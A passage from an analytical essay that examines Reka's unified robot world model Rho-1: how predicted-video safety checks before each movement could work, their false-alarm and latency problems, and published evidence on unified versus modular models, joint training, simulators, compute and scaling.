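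Video also misses many causes of injury, such as force and temperature. A gripper holding a finger gently looks almost the same as one crushing it, and a cup of hot tea may look like a cold one. Microsoft's Rho-alpha model uses touch sensing, and the company is working on adding force sensing. Reka has not mentioned either for Rho-1.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a robot makes one movement every two seconds, or 10,000 in about five and a half hours, and one of them would hurt someone. If the check catches 90% of harmful movements and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, it will probably catch the harmful movement, but it will also stop about 100 harmless ones, or one about every three minutes. The owner may well switch the check off. To be practical, it would need a false-alarm rate closer to one in 10,000.

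To check a movement before making it, a robot would have to wait for Rho-1 to simulate the outcome, and the distilled version takes about a second to make a clip. In that time, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second covers 50 centimetres, and a child can reach into its path. A careful check would also need more than one clip, because the same movement can have several outcomes. Comparing five possible movements, with ten simulated outcomes for each, would take 50 clips.

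A robot could use shorter, rougher clips, and several chips could generate them in parallel. For many checks, the approximate position of a hand matters more than a sharp picture. But there is still a tradeoff between speed and safety. The fast mode of Yan and colleagues' model, for example, predicts only actions, so there is no video to check.

**Stopping the movement.** A prediction prevents nothing unless the system acts on it. The simplest rule is to carry out a movement only if the estimated probability of harm is below a fixed limit $\tau$:

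$$P(\text{harm} \mid o, a) < \tau$$

Someone has to define harm, choose the limit and build a component that recognizes harm in a predicted video. The 1X model has a component that scores predicted futures, but the score measures progress towards completing the task. A robot that maximizes such a score could choose a faster route even if it passes close to someone's face.

Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm on a table can usually freeze safely, but a humanoid on stairs may fall, and a robot holding a pan of hot oil should put it down first. The rule therefore needs a safe alternative for each situation.

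A further difficulty with using a single network is that its mistakes may not be independent. If Rho-1 fails to detect a glass door, it may plan a movement through the door, predict that the arm will pass through empty space, and then classify the movement as safe. A separate checker with its own sensors would be more likely to catch the mistake. Limits on speed and force would also help, because they work even when every prediction is wrong. This is a good reason to keep some separate components in a robot, even if one network does everything else.

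A direct test would run the same policy with and without the simulated check and count the harmful events, unnecessary stops and completed tasks. It would have to include people reaching into the arm's path, fragile objects and misleading instructions. It would also need many trials, because showing with 95% confidence that harm happens less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of operation without a harmful event. Much of this testing could happen in simulation, with dummies in place of people, before any trials on real robots.

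Reka has a framework for responsible AI and model risk, but it does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of Rho-1 or shown the model rejecting a movement because of a predicted consequence. A rule written for a kitchen robot would not carry over to a weapon, which matters because the merger announcement lists "autonomous defense" among the applications of Reka's models.

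## The argument for one model instead of several

Reka considers unification "the core prerequisite for physical AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that can act in the physical world. The argument has four premises:

1. Handoffs between models add delay and lose context.
2. One network trained end to end avoids this.
3. Learning several kinds of data together improves each.
4. The present limits come mainly from scale and data, and will shrink with more of both.

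The conclusion is that a single model is the better foundation for acting in the physical world. The first two premises are close to Reka's own wording. The conclusion also depends on the other two. If joint training didn't help, or if drift and unreliable grounding were permanent, a chain of good specialist models would be the safer choice.

### What a handoff costs

Most of the delay in a pipeline comes from the computation inside its models. Sending a two-megabyte clip between machines in the same data centre takes only a few thousandths of a second. A single network still has to do much of that computation. For example, Rho-1 has to generate a shot plan, much as a pipeline's language model has to generate a prompt.

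Rho-1 saves time on processing input because its KV cache already covers earlier pictures and clips, while a specialist model has to process any clip it receives from scratch. Handoffs between different companies' services also take longer, since each request may have to wait in a queue.

A handoff between models does not have to slow a robot's movements. A planner can choose a new step every few seconds while a small policy corrects the arm many times per second.

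*Vesta* (Bjorck, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that handoffs lose context. It presents an 8-billion-parameter planner from NVIDIA that tells a robot what to do next. The researchers tested several kinds of memory on recorded tasks such as folding shirts and refilling a shelf. The planner scored 49.7 out of 100 with only written notes of its earlier steps, 63.1 with only earlier camera frames, and 75.9 with both. With notes alone, it too often chose to continue the current step. Reducing a scene's history to words can therefore lose much of the information needed for the next decision.

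However, software remedied this simply by putting a selection of old frames and notes back into the planner's prompt, and a pipeline can do the same.

Gemini Robotics-ER 2, for example, is a planner that directs other tools. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, it accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text. That text can include function calls, which are requests in a fixed format that other software carries out. To put a cup on a shelf, the planner might call one function to move the arm to the cup and another to close the gripper, then check a new camera image before continuing. It can also coordinate several robots.

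The planner accepts up to 131,072 tokens of input, so it can keep a long history even if each tool receives only a narrow request. The missing context matters most when a tool needs information that is hard to put into words, such as how a towel hangs from the gripper.

### The case for separate parts

Bjorck and colleagues make the case against long chains of specialists. They argue that using a different model for each skill adds delay, complicates the software and lets one model's error spread to the rest. The errors add up quickly. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 77% of the time:

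$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Rho-1 is a single network, but it still works in steps. It writes a plan, makes a picture from it and uses the picture for the next request, so a mistake in the plan can spoil every later step. Merging the models removes only the errors that arise when one model passes work to another, such as a request that leaves out a necessary detail.

Separate parts also give a developer places to put checks. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of errors, and the system retries the step once when an error is caught. Each step now succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the chain of five succeeds 94% of the time. A developer could check Rho-1's plans, boxes and pictures too, but not the information its streams exchange through attention, because that information has no readable form.

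Vesta is only a partial merger. It combines localization, navigation, reasoning and planning, which all produce text, but passes each step to GR00T N1.6, a separate policy that moves the arms. Bjorck and colleagues tested this arrangement on three tasks that require memory, such as searching a set of drawers without opening the same one twice. With 20 attempts per task, the policy's average success rate was 38 percentage points higher with Vesta than alone, and 25 points higher than with Qwen3-VL, the general model from which they built Vesta.

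The researchers could make this comparison because they could change the planner while keeping the same policy. They also found that the policy caused most of the remaining failures, so they knew which part to improve. With Rho-1, it would be harder to tell whether a wrong movement came from misreading the scene, from a bad plan or from the action output. The experiment is good evidence for merging several planning skills into one model, but it doesn't show that the planner should also control the arm.

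Being able to replace one part of a system is especially useful while models improve quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) analyses an index that combines results from many robot benchmarks. In late November, nine of the ten highest-ranked systems were less than three months old. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, general language models that control robots by writing code, took the top two places, above every model with an architecture designed for robots. A developer who uses such a model as a planner can replace it with a newer one, while Reka would have to retrain Rho-1.

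The same results also show the weakness of this approach. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50 in tokens, which comes to about 30 minutes and $115 per finished task. That is too slow for a robot that has to catch a falling cup. Black Forest Labs also regards latency and size as the practical limits of the leading reasoning models. A developer could address this by combining a large planner with a small, fast policy such as FLUX 3 Action.

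Reka's best reply to the case for separate models is that end-to-end training lets the network learn what to pass between its parts. In a pipeline, an engineer has to decide this in advance and may leave out something useful, such as how a towel hangs. End-to-end training therefore has an advantage in tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

The drawback of a single model is that any change to the network can affect everything it does, whereas a new video generator in a pipeline of separate models cannot make the language model worse. When Bjorck and colleagues trained a version of their model only on navigation, it scored zero on all the other tests. Developers can prevent this by mixing the training data, but they still have to repeat every test after an update.

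One network can therefore avoid the losses at handoffs between models, but it still has some delay and can still accumulate errors. Whether the benefit justifies giving up replaceable parts depends largely on how much the abilities improve by sharing a network.

### Does learning several kinds of data together help?

The Decoder describes a study by Meta and New York University in which one model learned text, images and video from scratch without the different kinds of data interfering with each other. The argument for one model requires more than this, because it assumes that each kind of data improves how the model learns the others.

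Bjorck and colleagues tested this for skills that produce text. They kept the architecture, the starting model and the total training budget the same and changed only the data:

| Training data | Navigation | Reasoning about scenes | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | 54.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning and locating only | 0 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| Everything | 55.5 | 70.5 | 69.9 |

The combined model did best in every column, even though it had a smaller budget for each skill. The difference in navigation could be due to chance, because the test has 1,839 routes and a margin of error of about three percentage points. The gain in reasoning is more convincing. But none of these models generates images, so the experiment provides no evidence about Rho-1's generation stream.

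**Images and actions.** *HALO* (Shou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model much closer in design to Rho-1. HALO has 4.5 billion parameters and three sets of layers, for text, images and actions, joined by shared attention. The researchers first trained it to answer questions about pictures, predict future frames and output robot movements. They then adapted it to RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks, and repeated the process with less of the initial training. RoboTwin's hard setting changes the scenes at random, but the demonstrations used to adapt the model came only from clean scenes.

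| Initial training | Success, easy | Success, hard |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of data | 75.3% | 21.2% |
| Without frame prediction | 58.2% | 10.5% |
| Without frame prediction or picture questions | 42.9% | 3.9% |
| None | 32.4% | 0% |

Learning to predict frames doubled the success rate in the hard setting. This result is the best evidence for the premise. Each figure comes from about 5,000 attempts, so the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

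The experiment cannot show exactly why this helped. The data for frame prediction consisted of robot recordings and first-person videos of people handling objects, so removing the task also removed footage that HALO might have learned from in another way. A stricter test would give a second model the same footage but train it to recognize what happens instead of generating the next frame.

**Pictures as a step in reasoning.** A model can also generate a picture before it acts, as Rho-1 might do when it plans by simulation. Shou and colleagues let HALO write down its reasoning, generate a picture of the next subgoal, or do both:

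| Before moving | Success, easy | Success, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.3% | 21.2% |
| Written reasoning | 76.1% | 22.5% |
| Picture of the subgoal | 77.8% | 18.3% |
| Both | 80.5% | 26.4% |

In the hard setting, an imagined picture alone lowered HALO's score by about three points, while adding one to written reasoning raised it by about four. The drop may occur because the model draws an unfamiliar scene incorrectly and then acts on the mistake. Written reasoning may prevent some of these mistakes by identifying the right object first.

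Yang and colleagues found a similar benefit for Omni on about 200 spatial questions. It answered 27% correctly without reasoning, 28% after reasoning in words and 34% after generating views of the scene from other angles. Generating views gave 14 more correct answers than not reasoning, which is promising but limited evidence. A pipeline could also use a separate generator to produce those views.

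Omni's results also show how hard it is to compare a combined model with specialists. Omni scored 54 on GenEval 2, which tests how well a model follows prompts, while the best of three specialized image generators scored 42. Without prepared descriptions and visual tokens, Omni scored 29, lower than all three. Its lead therefore seems to come from this preparation rather than from better image generation.

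The evidence that learning to generate images improves understanding is weaker. Yang and colleagues compared Omni with a version of Qwen3-VL built on the same language model. Of the 15 tests with scores for both, Omni did better on seven and worse on eight, including both video tests. Omni was at a slight disadvantage because it had less refinement after its main training, but a strong benefit from generation should still have shown up more clearly.

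### Foresight without future pictures

A robot policy may learn to look ahead without predicting any pictures. In *AdaPolicy*, another team (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to predict two successive groups of movements. Its main part outputs the first group and an internal summary of what the situation will be afterwards. A second part then has to predict the next group from that summary alone.

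Suppose the first group of movements closes the gripper around a cup and the second lifts it. To predict the lift, the summary has to contain something about where the cup and gripper will be. The training adds the errors for the two groups:

$$L = L_{\text{current}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{next}}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second error. The developers remove the second part after training, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

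They compared this method with an ordinary policy and with one that also learned to predict features of the future camera picture:

| Training target | MetaWorld, 50 tasks | RoboTwin 2.0, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Current movements | 67.8% | 63.8% |
| Current movements and features of the future picture | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Current and next movements | 81.2% | 72.4% |

Predicting the next movements was clearly better on MetaWorld, another set of simulated robot tasks. On RoboTwin, its lead over picture features was small enough to be due to chance, and it shrank to 0.8 points with a different visual encoder. On six tasks with a physical robot, AdaPolicy raised the average success rate from 77.0% to 86.3%. It gained 18 points at pressing buttons and 14 at threading a shoelace. The ordinary policy already succeeded every time on two of the six tasks.

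This weakens the argument for predicting everything a camera will see. Learning to predict wallpaper, shadows and other details that don't affect the next movement uses model capacity. But the experiment used features from an existing image encoder, not generated video, so it isn't a direct test against a world action model. AdaPolicy also needs recordings that include the robot's movements, whereas video prediction can learn from the much larger supply of ordinary video.

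The two methods could be combined. The AdaPolicy paper cites an earlier model, Fast-WAM, whose results suggest that much of the benefit of video comes from learning to predict it during training rather than from generating it while the robot works. If so, Rho-1 could learn from video and still skip the slow step of generating it when controlling an arm.

### Should the simulator be part of the model?

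In Reka's June merger announcement, Malinowski described the company's joint approach with Moonvalley as "unifying simulation and reasoning in a single system". Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, also expects large, general networks to win, but would keep the simulator separate.

Vedder thinks robot learning will follow the same path as language models. It would begin with very large-scale imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded behaviour. Reinforcement learning would come next, rewarding the network for the results of its own attempts.

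Vedder thinks imitation is not enough because training a network only on observation does little to teach it which actions cause which results. Because people look at a kettle before they lift it, the network might learn that looking is part of the task. More demonstrations can correct such mistakes, but providing them for every new task would take too much work.

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and on a real robot someone has to put the objects back each time and deal with the failures. Vedder's solution is to copy real situations into a conventional simulator, train the network there and return it to the real robot. Engineers program the rules of motion into this kind of simulator, so the network that controls the robot doesn't have to generate video.

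Vedder's account partly supports joint learning. Vedder describes GPT-6 Astra as the first publicly released model of its kind to learn from both first-person human recordings and remotely operated robots, and credits this training for its ability to do basic robot tasks without further preparation. But this doesn't show that the model should also make videos.

The main objection to conventional simulators is that they cannot cover enough of the world. *learned sims* gives the example of an egg that cracks, pours out and sizzles in a pan. The essay argues that simulators will have to learn from data, because writing accurate rules for every such material and event would be hopeless. If so, a video model such as Rho-1 would be more useful for training robots.

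However, World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) argues that even internet-scale video does not systematically cover the objects, physical properties and failures that reliable robots need to learn from. A model that has rarely seen a jar slip from a gripper may predict that the gripper will always hold it.

Conventional simulators are probably the better choice for drawers and boxes, and learned ones for eggs and paint. Either kind can be a separate program or network. A separate simulator is easier to test for mistakes, and a developer can correct it without changing the policy. This is useful in reinforcement learning, because a policy tends to exploit any mistake that earns it a reward. If a simulated jar never slips, for example, the policy may learn to hold it too loosely.

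### How much computing Rho-1 may have used

The argument from scale is more plausible if Rho-1 is small compared with what is possible. A rough estimate of its training compute assumes 320 NVIDIA H100 chips running for about 90 days:

$$320 \times 90 \times 24 \approx 690{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

An H100 can perform at most about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Real training runs reach only part of this, and 40% is a reasonable assumption:

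$$690{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

The result is an estimate, not a figure from Reka. At 30% or 50% utilization, it would be about 0.7 or $1.2 \times 10^{24}$.

This is a modest amount of computation. Meta put the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly 40 times as much. Reka has also used larger clusters. VentureBeat's *Reka releases Reka Core, its multimodal language model to rival GPT-4* quotes a co-founder as saying the company used "thousands of H100s" for Reka Core in 2024. Two thousand H100s could do the computation estimated for Rho-1 in about two weeks.

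The estimate also gives a sense of the amount of data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the total number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters that process each token, and $D$ the number of tokens. If every token used all 19 billion parameters, $10^{24}$ operations would cover about 9 trillion tokens. If each token passed through one of two equal streams, and so used only half the parameters, the same number of operations would cover about 18 trillion.

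At Cosmos 3's rate of tokens per hour, all 10,865 hours of Reka's household recordings come to roughly 60 billion tokens, less than 1% of either total. Even if Reka used them, Rho-1 would have needed far more data from elsewhere. According to The Decoder, the study by Meta and New York University found that visual abilities need disproportionately more training data than language. So Reka has plenty of room to scale up, but it would need much more video as well as more chips.

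### Would scale fix the present limits?

There is good evidence that larger models of this general type make better predictions. Shukor (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, found that models trained from scratch on several kinds of data follow scaling laws much like those of language models. Such laws often have this form:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

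The loss $L$ falls as the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ increase. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models, and $E$ is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. Shukor recommends increasing parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion.

But a lower average loss doesn't guarantee that a particular fault will disappear. The evidence differs for each of the limits that Reka acknowledges.

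A larger model should add smaller errors to each clip, but these can still build up over a long video, a problem called drift. Krea and Helios both reduced drift by training on imperfect frames, using models smaller than Rho-1. Their results suggest that the training method matters at least as much as size.

Reka's own results suggest that the right data can matter more than scale. The small Reka Edge did better than Google's much more general Gemini 3 Pro at finding objects in still images, a task called grounding. Video is harder partly because of the input, as models in Reka's physics tests seem to have skipped some frames. A larger network can't recover frames it never receives, but more computing power would let it process more frames at a higher resolution.

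**Editing.** On FiVE, a test of video editing, Omni made the requested change correctly 72% of the time, compared with 48% for DMT, the best specialized method. But editing also requires preserving the rest of the video, and Wan-Edit, a specialized method that scored 47%, did this better. It kept the background closer to the original and altered the structure of the scene only about a third as much. Omni's videos are also limited to 480 by 640 pixels and 12 seconds. Yang and colleagues believe these shortcomings will diminish with scale, but they don't present a measured trend.

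In Runway's robot control experiment, 100 times more video reduced the average placement error from about 18 centimetres to 16. If the same proportional improvement continued, another hundredfold increase would reduce it to about 14. Playground found much faster progress among language models, but general ability does not explain all of that progress. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 362 points higher than its scores in coding and general intelligence predict, giving it about eight times the predicted odds of outscoring a rival. Playground believes that laboratories are now training their models specifically for robots, though public results cannot confirm this.

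These results support the premise's claim about data better than its claim about scale. Suitable recordings and training methods seem to help with all four problems, while a larger model trained in the same way might still have some of them. Reka could test this by training several sizes of Rho-1 on the same data and measuring each problem separately. It does not appear to have published such a comparison for drift, grounding or editing, so there is no trend to use in predicting how a larger Rho-1 would perform.
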